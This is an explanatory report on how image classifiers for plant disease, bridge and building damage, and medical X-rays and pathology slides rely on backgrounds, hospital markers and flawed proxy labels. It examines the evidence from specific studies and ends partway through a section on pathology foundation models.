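Molhi and colleagues tested a network's use of the background more directly. They took 20,638 PlantVillage pictures of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes and trained a network on them. Then they trained it further on a mix of original pictures, leaves on a black background, and leaves on random blurred noise, to make the background useless for telling the classes apart. They tested the resulting network on three versions of the same 3,109 held-out pictures.

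| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 98.97% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% |
| Background only | 23.58% |
| Random guessing among 15 classes | 6.7% |

Molhi and colleagues summarize this with a Background Bias Coefficient, which is the accuracy on whole pictures minus the accuracy on backgrounds, divided by the accuracy on whole pictures. Here it is (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97, or 0.762. A value nearer to 1 is supposed to mean less dependence on the background, and they interpret 0.762 to mean that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf.

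That reading is wrong. A network that ignored the background would still be right 6.7% of the time by chance, so its coefficient would be 0.93, not 1. Subtracting chance from both scores raises the coefficient in this experiment to 0.82. More importantly, the accuracy on backgrounds measures how well the network does with the background alone, which could differ from how much it uses the background when the leaf is also visible.

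The cut-outs are also imperfect. Molhi and colleagues separated leaf from background with fixed color limits, and they acknowledge that leaf outlines may remain in the background pictures and that the method can fail on badly discolored leaves. Discoloration is often the symptom, so if the program left a brown patch in the background, the network could have identified the disease from it, and the 23.58% would overstate how much the network used the paper behind the leaf. Molhi and colleagues argue that comparisons remain valid because they cut out every picture in the same way, but the errors could still be more common for some diseases than for others.

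An accuracy of 96.62% on cut-out leaves doesn't rule out capture bias either. A network that told the classes apart only by the tint that each afternoon's light gave the leaves would do very well on cut-out leaves and fall to chance on empty backgrounds. It would get the best possible coefficient without being able to recognize any disease.

The results also can't show whether the remedy worked, because the paper reports the three-way test only for the final network. For the network before the extra training, it reports only the accuracy on whole pictures, 99.13%, and not the accuracy on leaves or backgrounds alone. The extra training might have lowered the background score from, say, 60% to 23.58%, or hardly changed it.

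### How newer models do outdoors

Tests on field pictures avoid some of these difficulties, and the recent results are no better than the 2016 ones. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) reports F1 scores for disease, which balance missed cases against false alarms. A network trained on PlantVillage scored 98.91% on PlantVillage's own test pictures but 11.46% on PlantDoc, a collection of plants photographed in natural surroundings. Training on PlantDoc and testing on PlantVillage gave 31.87%, which is higher but still poor.

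*TinyCNN* (2026) examined the same drop in accuracy using saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's output. When accuracy collapsed, influence shifted from the leaf to the background. This fits the idea that the network had learned to use backgrounds, but a cluttered garden might also disrupt a network trained only on leaves against plain paper.

Accuracy fell almost as far in a grape study, which also showed that external test sets can overlap with the training data. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) trained a network on PlantVillage's grape leaves. It scored 99.84% on held-out PlantVillage pictures and 100% on two other public collections. When they compared the files, they found that one of those collections contained all 4,062 of PlantVillage's grape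 pictures and that the other shared 1,598 pictures with PlantVillage. On GVLiD, an independent set of vineyard photographs with the same four classes, the network scored 16.67%, below the 25% that random guessing would average.

Some vineyard pictures are easier to classify. Networks trained and tested on another vineyard collection, from Portugal, scored between 96% and 98%. Its photographers mostly framed single leaves in full view. The label "field images" is therefore weak evidence that a test resembles the photos a farmer would take with a phone.

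The kind of network matters somewhat. Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, trained seven models on PlantVillage potato leaves and tested them on 945 pictures from Africa, Peru, a farming app and the internet. Three convolutional networks, the older standard design, had average F1 scores of 30% to 34%. Four transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image more directly, ranged from 35% to 61%. (CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to written descriptions, managed 66% without any training on these leaves.)

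Benabbas and colleagues attribute the transformers' better results to their use of context across the whole image, but the weakest transformer scored only slightly higher than the convolutional networks. One convolutional network scored between 14% and 48%, depending on which part of the PlantVillage data it was trained on. The share of healthy leaves also rose from 7% of the training pictures to 28% of the field pictures, so a network that had learned to label few leaves healthy would lose accuracy even if it recognized both blights perfectly.

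### The sugar beet network that used the agar

In all these cases, researchers had to infer from scores what a network might be using. Plant scientists and computer scientists in Germany directly observed a network using the wrong cues, then tried to correct it. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease that does more damage to sugar beet leaves than any other.

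The researchers grew beets in a greenhouse and sprayed some with fungal spores. Nine, 14 and 19 days later, they punched discs two centimeters wide out of the leaves and set them on agar, a nutrient gel. They photographed these discs, along with discs from unsprayed plants, daily for five days. Their hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of light, including near-infrared, which people can't see. They also made ordinary color images from three of the bands. About half of the samples from sprayed plants had visible spots, and some of the rest looked like healthy leaves to the human eye.

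One network learned to sort the hyperspectral images into healthy and infected, and another learned to do the same with the color images. The first had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, and the second had 89%. The team was suspicious of the 99% because the task is hard. They produced saliency maps for the test images and grouped similar maps. The hyperspectral network relied on large areas of the leaf for healthy discs, but on the agar for infected discs, even when the leaf had obvious spots.

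The agar did carry information, since the team found that the agar under healthy discs reflected light differently from the agar under infected ones. They call the agar a confounding factor, though in the stricter causal sense it is a proxy feature. The infection itself may have changed the agar, which would make it a real sign of disease in that laboratory, but it would not help in a field, where beets grow in soil.

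To correct the networks, plant physiologists reviewed the predictions and maps and decided that the background was never a good reason for a diagnosis. The team outlined the leaf in each image and retrained both networks from the same starting weights, with a penalty for relying on anything outside the outline. The hyperspectral network's maps then stayed on the leaf, and for infected discs they often highlighted the spots that the network had barely used before.

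The corrected network's accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, but the ordinary test images still had the telltale agar, which gave the uncorrected network an advantage. The team had no images with neutral agar, so they painted over the background of the test images with a uniform average, taken from either the non-leaf areas of the training images or the full images.

| Hyperspectral test images | Before correction | After correction |
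|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the non-leaf average | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the full-image average | 50% | 82% |

Guessing between two classes gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the uncorrected network did no better than guessing once the agar was painted over. The corrected network did much better but still lost 8 to 13 points. Either it still relied partly on the background or the artificial backgrounds caused errors of their own. Schramowski and colleagues didn't test the network on beets from another greenhouse or a farm, so its accuracy there is unknown.

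The correction never fully worked for the color network. The team tried a very wide range of penalty strengths, but in some runs the maps still included the background, probably because color images of the leaf held too little information. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the visible range, which color images do not record, and could still identify infected discs that had no visible spots. Like the skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, the color network used a bad feature and worked from images that lacked enough information for the diagnosis.

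### Yellow leaves

A model can rely entirely on the leaf and still get the cause wrong. A tomato leaf may turn yellow because the plant lacks nitrogen, has a virus, or needs water. The yellowing is a real sign that something is wrong, but a grower given the wrong cause might fertilize a plant that has a virus or pull up one that only needs water.

A grower can often narrow down why a tomato plant is yellowing by looking at the whole plant. Nitrogen shortage usually shows first in the older, lower leaves, because the plant moves its nitrogen into new growth. Tomato yellow leaf curl virus mostly affects the young leaves at the top, curling them and turning their edges yellow. A picture of one picked leaf on gray paper doesn't show where on the plant it grew. PlantVillage has 5,357 pictures of the virus but no class for nitrogen shortage or drought, so a model trained on it can only classify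 a plant short of nitrogen or water as diseased or healthy.

Citrus greening, PlantVillage's largest class, causes blotchy yellowing that can look like zinc deficiency, so growers send leaves for a DNA test to be sure. Mohanty and colleagues wrote that laboratory tests are always more reliable than diagnosis from visible symptoms, and that early disease is often hard to identify by eye.

Look-alike symptoms also cause errors when training and test pictures come from the same place. Canoski and colleagues trained and tested a network on GVLiD's vineyard pictures. It recognized every healthy leaf and every case of black rot, but only 74% of the leaves with esca, a disease of the vine's wood, and 81% of those with leaf blight. The researchers attribute this to similar symptoms.

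They also used a collection designed around this problem. It marks leaves with flavescence dorée (a serious grapevine disease that insects spread), leaves with esca, and leaves with misleadingly similar symptoms. Models had to find and classify the marked leaves in pictures of whole vines. The best model scored 0.57 on a standard detection measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for the best model on a collection of mildew symptoms. The vine pictures are also crowded with overlapping leaves, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the look-alike symptoms.

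### Greenness measured from space

Satellites can cover far more land than a phone, but they usually record something even less specific than a yellow leaf. The most common measure is the normalized difference vegetation index, or NDVI. Chlorophyll absorbs red light, while the inner structure of a leaf reflects near-infrared light strongly, so the index compares the two:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

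In an invented but realistic example, a dense, healthy crop reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light, so its NDVI is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. A dense crop under stress reflects 40% and 10%, which gives 0.60. A third crop is healthy but covers only half the ground, and the bare soil between its rows reflects 30% and 20%. The satellite averages crop and soil together, which gives 0.52, so the sparse healthy field has a lower NDVI than the dense stressed one. NDVI also falls when healthy wheat ripens and loses its greenness.

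The index can also react late. When water runs short, plants first close the pores in their leaves, which slows growth and warms the leaves. They may keep most of their chlorophyll for some time, so the field can stay green while the crop is already losing yield. More training on greenness alone would not help a model detect this stage, but a thermal camera might, because it can measure the warmer leaves.

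Greenness causes a different problem when researchers use it to make the labels. If a program marks every field with a low NDVI as "stressed", the labels are only proxies for stress, and a model trained on them will learn to predict greenness. To find out whether the model detects drought, researchers would have to check its predictions against a reference measurement, such as the pressure needed to force water out of a freshly cut leaf.

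## Can images show whether a bridge, road or building is sound?

A structure is sound if it can still carry its loads safely. Engineers can test a structure directly by hitting concrete with a hammer, drilling out a core, or walking through a damaged house. These tests are slow and often close a lane of traffic, so inspectors mostly judge structures by how the surface looks, and developers train models on pictures of the same surfaces. But cracks, rust stains and missing roofing are less closely related to soundness than they seem.

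### Cracks and rust

Most crack models perform segmentation, marking every pixel in a picture as crack or background. A crack usually appears as a thin dark line because little light gets into it. The shadow of a cable, a joint between two slabs and a trickle of dirty water can look much the same. On *CERBERUS* (2025), a benchmark for crack detectors, one model found every crack in the simpler scenes. In more complicated scenes, it missed some cracks and labeled seams and shadows as cracks. It also labeled graffiti as a crack with high certainty.

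Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crack Detection*, measured how well models detect cracks on unfamiliar surfaces. They trained each model twice, once on a large public collection of crack images and once on that collection plus training images from two others. One of the added collections contains photographs, and the other contains laser scans of Georgia highways, in which the shade of a pixel shows the height of the pavement. The test images were the same both times. In the table, precision is the share of pixels marked as crack that were crack, and recall is the share of crack pixels that the model marked.

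| Model and test images | Precision, collection new to the model | Precision, collection in training | Recall, new | Recall, in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResUNet, photographs | 59% | 85% | 73% | 74% |
| CrackSAM, photographs | 55% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| ResUNet, laser scans | 30% | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| CrackSAM, laser scans | 32% | 70% | 76% | 74% |

Recall hardly fell on the new collections. Almost all of the loss was in precision, so the models still found most of the cracks but also marked a lot of sound surface as cracked. Zhang and colleagues report that surface texture, road markings and shadows easily interfered with crack detection by ResUNet, a standard network.

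Some of the false marks are less serious than they sound. If a crack is two pixels wide and a model draws it four pixels wide, precision is 50% even though the model has found the crack and nothing else. CrackSAM, which adapts a general-purpose segmentation model, often drew cracks too wide. The laser scans were also probably a new kind of image for the models, as well as a new kind of road. (Laser scanning has an advantage of its own, since shadows and stains have no depth. Joints do.)

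These errors are weak evidence of shortcuts. A shadow looks like a crack but doesn't tend to accompany one, so a model that confuses the two isn't necessarily relying on a proxy feature. To show a shortcut, researchers would have to find something that often appears with cracks in the training pictures, remove it, and see whether the model still finds the crack. Crack researchers mostly compare accuracy across image collections instead. A fairly direct remedy for look-alikes is to train the model on many shadows, stains and markings labeled as background. *CrackSegFlow* (2026) describes doing this by painting artificial cracks onto crack-free backgrounds, partly based on about 1,000 drone photographs from Illinois.

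Even a model that traced every crack perfectly would not be measuring strength. *Inspect Any Crack* (2026) goes further than most work by checking its measurements against a proper reference, 41 crack widths taken with a caliper, from 0.5 to 7.6 millimeters. But width alone doesn't show how dangerous a crack is. Engineers expect reinforced concrete to crack a little in ordinary use, because the steel bars inside carry the tension once the concrete has cracked. A wide crack in a sidewalk may be harmless, while a hairline crack at a weld in a steel girder can grow under traffic until the girder breaks. The danger depends on what caused the crack, how deep it goes, which part it is in and whether it is still growing, and a single close-up shows little of this.

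Rust color is also a poor guide to strength. A brown stain shows that iron has rusted somewhere, possibly in a loose bolt higher up that doesn't affect the strength of the concrete below. Strength depends on how much steel is left. A bar that has rusted from 16 millimeters thick to 14 has lost 23% of its cross-section, but the surface stain could look the same as when the loss was 2%. Salt can also corrode deep pits into a bar without staining the surface much.

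### Damage below the surface

Road salt that seeps into a concrete deck eventually reaches the steel bars and makes them rust. Rust takes up more room than the steel it replaces, so it forces the concrete apart, and the top layer separates from the rest at about the level of the bars. Engineers call this delamination. From above, the deck can look normal until traffic breaks away pieces of the loose layer.

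The oldest way to find delamination is sounding, in which an inspector drags chains across the deck or taps it with a hammer and listens for a hollow note. Infrared thermography detects differences in surface temperature. The air pocket under a loose layer acts as an insulator, so on a warming morning the concrete above it looks hotter than its surroundings, according to Roads & Bridges' *Finding the right match*. Ground-penetrating radar sends electromagnetic waves into the deck and picks up the reflections from the steel and other boundaries, according to *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025). Radar is sensitive to moisture and probably to salt, so it tends to flag concrete where rust is likely, whether or not the layers have separated.

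*Reliability of Nondestructive Evaluation of Concrete Bridge Decks* (Balakumaran and Behravan, 2025) compared radar and infrared with ordinary inspections, which are mainly visual, on 25 decks in Virginia. On eight decks the inspectors had recorded no area in poor or severe condition, yet radar flagged between 3% and 29% of the surface. On another deck the inspectors had rated the entire surface poor or severe, while radar flagged 10% and infrared 6%. Across all 25 decks, the visual ratings had no apparent correlation with either instrument's results. Nobody drilled cores from these decks, so the comparison can't show which method was wrong. The results suggest that a model trained on the visual ratings would learn something different from what the instruments measure.

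Balakumaran and Behravan drilled 44 cores from one bridge, on Interstate 81. They found delamination at 10 of the locations and compared the results with six surveys that consultants had made between 2015 and 2019.

| Survey | Delaminated locations found | Found within 12 inches | Correct on all 44 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, 2015 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 33 |
| Infrared, 2017 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 35 |
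| Chain dragging, 2017 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 34 |
| Infrared, 2019 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 31 |
| Automated sounding, 2019 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 34 |
| Chain dragging, 2019 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 33 |

A survey that called the whole deck sound would have been correct on 34 cores, as many as the better of the two chain-dragging teams. The last column therefore gives almost no information about how useful a survey is. The first two columns give more, but they are rough because they are based on ten damaged spots. Balakumaran and Behravan calculated that a precise estimate would take 692 cores, too many to drill in a bridge that is in use. Some of the damage may also have occurred after the 2015 scan.

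The infrared results are disappointing, but the scans were taken from moving vehicles, and scans lose detail at speed. Other studies have had better results. In *Comparison of NDT Methods for Assessment of a Concrete Bridge Deck*, infrared, chain dragging and a method that analyzes the echo of a small impact all agreed reasonably well with eight cores. *Bridge Deck Delamination Segmentation Based on Aerial Thermography* (2019) also reports that aerial infrared images agreed with hammer sounding and cores on a deck in Nebraska.

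The Nebraska inspectors drew chalk lines around the delaminated areas as they hammered. A model trained on photographs taken afterward could learn to detect the chalk instead of the damage, just as a model could rely on the surgical ink in the skin cancer pictures. Patches could mislead a model in a similar way. They are easy to see because new concrete has a different color, and they show where a deck was damaged before it was repaired. A model could learn to label patched decks as damaged and unpatched decks as sound. It is not known whether any deck model does this. Finding out would require images and measurements of the same concrete. Kooban, Radlińska and Argüelles (2024) gathered such data on four Pennsylvania bridges, using surface photographs, infrared, radar and sounding, in *Bridge Deck Non-Destructive Evaluation Testing*.

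### How much inspectors disagree

Inspectors' visual ratings are the most plentiful labels for bridges, so the quality of those ratings limits what a model can learn. US inspectors rate a bridge's deck, its superstructure (the girders and other parts that carry the deck) and its substructure (the supports) on a scale from 0 to 9. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) introduced national inspection standards in 1971 but didn't comprehensively study how reliable the inspections were until the late 1990s.

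FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) tested 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. They completed ten tasks, including six routine inspections, with the same tools and instructions. Among them, the inspectors gave each part of a bridge an average of four or five different ratings. The researchers estimated that 95% of ratings would fall within about two points of the average, so one inspector could rate a part 4 and another could rate it 8.

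The inspectors' ratings differed from the research team's reference ratings 58% of the time. The reference ratings could be wrong too, but the inspectors disagreed with each other so much that at least 48% of their ratings must have been wrong, whatever the correct ratings were. The inspectors tended to rate parts in good condition too low and parts in poor condition too high.

In two other tasks, the inspectors looked for specific defects at close range. On one bridge, all 42 noticed that the paint was failing and 41 noticed general corrosion, but only three found a crack that the researchers had planted in a weld, and two found a missing rivet head. On the other bridge, inspectors found just 3.9% of the cracks in welds. This kind of inspection is supposed to catch such defects, but the inspectors mostly reported more conspicuous signs. Those who found cracks tended to use a flashlight,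 get closer to the welds and take more time. FHWA also reports that only 6 of 22 teams surveying decks came within five percentage points of the amount of delamination the researchers had measured.

New York State later set up its own study of inspectors because it considered its inspection program robust enough that the national results might not apply, according to UTRC, a university transportation research center. In the Interstate 81 surveys, a smaller check on the same problem, two teams dragged chains over the same deck two years apart. The first team reported delamination on 11.6% of the surface and the second on 3.0%, though delamination doesn't heal. The second team had also mapped the deck's patches incorrectly, so its mistakes may have come from copying field notes into a drawing.

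### What a model can learn from a rating

An inspector's rating is a label proxy because it records an opinion about the surface, not a measurement of strength. It still has some value, but it has two kinds of error, and training affects them differently.

Some of the error is scatter, which training can largely average out. For example, a support that should be rated 4 might get ratings of 4, 5, 5 and 6 from four inspectors. A model trained to minimize squared error on many such cases learns to predict the average rating for supports that look like this one, which is 5. It predicts 5 regardless of the weather or how rushed the day is, so it is more consistent than the inspectors.

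It is also one point too high every time. The inspectors shared that part of the error, so more pictures or more inspectors of the same kind would not remove it. The FHWA results suggest that real ratings contain errors like this, since inspectors rated the parts in poor condition too high. The weld cracks are a more extreme case. At most three inspectors found any one of them, so a majority vote would have labeled every cracked weld as sound. A model trained on those labels would learn to ignore cracks, and a model that detected every crack would be marked wrong on every cracked weld.

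Test scores against such labels can understate or overstate a model's accuracy. If the FHWA reference ratings are right, a model that gave the correct rating every time would have matched only 42% of the individual inspectors' ratings. On Interstate 81, a model that reproduced the 2017 chain-dragging map exactly would score 100% against that map but miss six of the ten delaminated locations and wrongly flag four sound ones.

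Developers can check the labels by measuring the property itself on some of the structures. A few dozen cores are too few to train a model, but they can show roughly how often the labels are wrong and in which direction. Where measurements are unavailable, developers can at least describe the output accurately, as the rating an inspector would probably give. A highway agency can use that prediction to decide where to send its inspectors first, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a structure needs no inspection. More than two decades after the inspector study, FHWA's *Linking NDE Data and Bridge Deck Performance* still describes a lack of objective, reliable and timely data from current methods, including the instruments.

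### Damage labels drawn from above

After a disaster, people need to know whether each building is safe to go back into and worth repairing. Satellites and aircraft can photograph a whole town within days, and models then sort its buildings by damage. The best-known set of categories is the Joint Damage Scale. A building with missing roof tiles or some water around it has minor damage, one with a partly collapsed roof or wall has major damage, and one that has collapsed completely is destroyed. "No damage" means that none of these signs is visible.

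That last category is the least reliable. An earthquake can crush the ground floor of an apartment block and bring the upper floors down nearly whole, with the roof in one piece. A flood can soak the walls and wiring, then drain away before the satellite passes. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, analysts used a system called HASTE to map about 72,000 buildings and flagged 8,400 as damaged. The system looks for damage inside each building's mapped outline, so it can miss buildings whose rubble has fallen outside it, as *HASTE* (2026) acknowledges. The European Union's Copernicus program uses a category called "possibly damaged", but *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) points out that this describes the analyst's uncertainty, not a physical state. Some researchers count these buildings as intact.

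In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) identified 11 public datasets for training models to assess damage from overhead images, all labeled from the images alone. They then compared drone and satellite labels for 15,814 buildings photographed after three hurricanes, and the labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7% of the time, so careless labeling can't explain most of the gap. The drone and satellite labels showed fairly similar numbers of destroyed buildings, but the satellite labels showed about a fifth more undamaged ones. The drone labels may be more accurate because drone images show more detail, but both sets could be wrong, especially about flooding.

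*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the labeling process, reports that a review committee changed 37% of annotators' first labels for satellite images, compared with 25% for images from crewed aircraft. Most annotators were high-school students, so professionals might need fewer corrections. The committee worked from the same images, though, so it could correct misreadings but not identify anything the camera had missed.

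Few studies compare image-based damage assessments with inspections on the ground, but Manzini and colleagues' 2025 paper describes two. One compared satellite radar with inspections of 172 buildings after the 2020 explosion in Beirut and found a correlation. In the other, a model's damage scores for 830 buildings had an average precision of 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers reduced the inspectors' categories to "damaged" and "undamaged". Average precision measures how well a model ranks damaged buildings above undamaged ones, with a maximum of 1. Random ranking would score about the share of buildings that were damaged, so the result is much more impressive if 20% were damaged than if 70% were.

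After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of inspections on the ground. People labeling the damage overstated it, and owners lost houses that could have been repaired. Assessments based on overhead images can therefore overstate damage as well as miss it.

Wildfires offer better data, because California's fire agency, CAL FIRE, sends inspectors to damaged buildings. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) uses these records to test a satellite method on the 2025 Los Angeles fires. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) describes a model that other researchers trained on about 18,000 ground-level photographs of homes, which can at least show the walls, with labels from damage inspectors. *Damage-TriageFormer* (2026) uses building outlines for the Los Angeles fires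 that came with CAL FIRE's inspection data, but annotators labeled the damage again from overhead images. Under rules that structural engineers helped write, the annotators first decide whether visible damage goes through the roof surface into the structure. This is a better test than whether the roof looks bad, but it still depends on what is visible.

### Tarps and shadows

A roof under a tarp or in shadow raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since the camera can't see the surface at all. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards*, dealt with the two cases differently. They used aerial photographs taken two to four days after a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. One model outlines the roofs, and another labels each roof pixel as intact, partly damaged, badly damaged, tarp-covered or shadowed. The result is a damage ratio for each square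 of the map:

damage ratio = damaged area / (damaged area + intact area)

Tarps count as damage, on the grounds that the roofing under them will need replacing. A tarp is a good proxy feature here because people rarely cover a sound roof after a tornado. Counting tarps also keeps a damaged roof in the total if it was covered before the airplane photographed it. A tarp is a weaker guide to the size of the damage, since it usually covers more than the hole. An earlier method that Sun and colleagues describe recorded partial damage only where there was a tarp, so it would have missed any partly damaged roof that nobody had covered yet.

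The damage ratio leaves out shadowed areas. This is better than guessing their condition, but it assumes that the hidden part of a roof resembles the visible part. Suppose a roof of 100 square meters has 20 damaged, 60 intact and 20 in shadow. The ratio is 20/80, or 25%, but the true figure could be from 20% to 40%. In one Joplin example the excluded area was only 6.9% of the roofs, which keeps the range narrow. A rival model, CLIPSeg, labeled most of the shadow in that example as damage. It seems to have used shadow as a shortcut for damage, but it may simply have been unable to tell dark roofing from a dark hole. Sun and colleagues didn't test the same roofs with and without shadows.

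On 81 test squares, the predicted ratio differed from the annotators' ratio by 6.66% on average. In 47 of the squares, every visible roof was completely damaged, which is comparatively easy to recognize. On the other 34, the average difference was 14.64%. The annotators also worked from the photographs, without inspecting the roofs in person, so these figures measure agreement with people looking at the same images. Sun and colleagues caution that the labels may not fully reflect the physical damage.

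The Joplin models did much worse on photographs of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. In all 45 test squares, they extended the roofs onto neighboring surfaces such as paved terraces, which training on the Joplin pictures had not prepared them to handle. Further training on fewer than 100 labeled Jamaican squares cut the average error in damaged area by 87%, but in one square where annotators put the damage ratio at 52%, the prediction went from 75% to 31%.

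## What do medical imaging models use besides the disease?

Researchers have looked for shortcuts in medical models more thoroughly than in models for roofs or bridges, partly because hospitals keep large archives of images with a diagnosis attached. A chest X-ray in such an archive shows the lungs, but also any tubes that doctors had already put in and traces of the machine that took it. A model can use some of these extra details as proxy features for disease.

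Most of the studies report an *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The hospital and its equipment

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether models trained to detect pneumonia at one hospital also work at others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two sources. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which technicians bring to patients too ill to go to the radiology department.

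A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals together, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. It also scored much lower on each of its training hospitals separately (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH). Networks trained at only one of the two had done about as well there (0.802 and 0.750), so the extra training data hadn't made the network any better at telling which patients within a hospital had pneumonia. The high combined score probably came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia images were from Mount Sinai and 80% of the rest were from the NIH, so a rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

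A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right about more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would have done little to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

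Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward patient or an emergency patient. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41% of the ward images showed pneumonia, compared with 33% of the emergency ones.

Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to test whether networks use such differences. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and the groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

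| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks scored on images from the hospitals they were trained on, and the lower they scored on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed little else. Each Indiana score is imprecise, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

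The labels, which came from radiologists' written reports, were also flawed. Software sorted the reports for two of the three sources. At Mount Sinai, it counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which may partly explain the hospital's high pneumonia rate. Doctors also need symptoms to diagnose pneumonia, so a label based on even a careful reading of an X-ray is a proxy for the disease.

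### COVID-19 X-rays from two different places

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on data with an even stronger link between source and disease. They took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and their negatives came from the NIH archive that Zech and colleagues had used. When they tested the detector on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half its performance. They then trained a detector on the Spanish data, and it also did badly on outside images. The Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region, but the negatives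 came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positives came from several hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of the drop. It was just as large with simpler networks. It was also as large when the test counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the image, which addresses the objection that some infected patients have normal-looking lungs.

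DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images, swapping the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This produces *counterfactual images*, in which one feature changes and everything else stays the same. They test reliance on a feature more directly than a drop in accuracy does. After the swap, the negative patient's predicted odds of having COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive patient's fell by a factor of about 280. These figures are less dramatic than they sound, since a millionfold rise could take a patient from one chance in ten million to about one in ten. But when the researchers instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none changed the positive image's score as much, and only four changed the negative image's score more. Because this example used one pair of images, it shows that the detector responded to markers but not how often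 they determined its answer.

The detectors did learn something about lungs. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lung area, and a second kind of network, trained to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 ones, changed the markers but also made the lungs cloudier. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease explained only a minority of the detectors' performance. That is plausible, though they inferred the share indirectly, from the half of the performance that disappeared on outside data and from evidence that some misleading cues, such as the patient's position, also carried over to that data.

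Later work suggests that careful data collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that check a collection for one kind of difference at a time. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three that medical professionals curated. The comparison covers only those two differences, so markers or posture could still reveal the diagnosis. The COVID-19 detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

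### Tissue slides from 34 centers

Developers now build on much larger models, but the problem remains. A *foundation model* is a general model, trained on a very large collection of data, that other developers adapt to particular tasks. In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, such a model converts a small patch of a microscope slide into a long list of numbers. A simpler classifier then uses the numbers to decide, for example, whether the patch contains a tumor. Laboratories cut, dye and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so slides from different hospitals look different. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that if one hospital contributes mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign, a classifier can use differences in the dye or scanner as a shortcut to tell malignant from benign tissue.

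de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centers. For each patch, they looked up the 50 patches whose numbers were most similar and calculated

robustness index = neighbors with the same cancer type / neighbors from the same center

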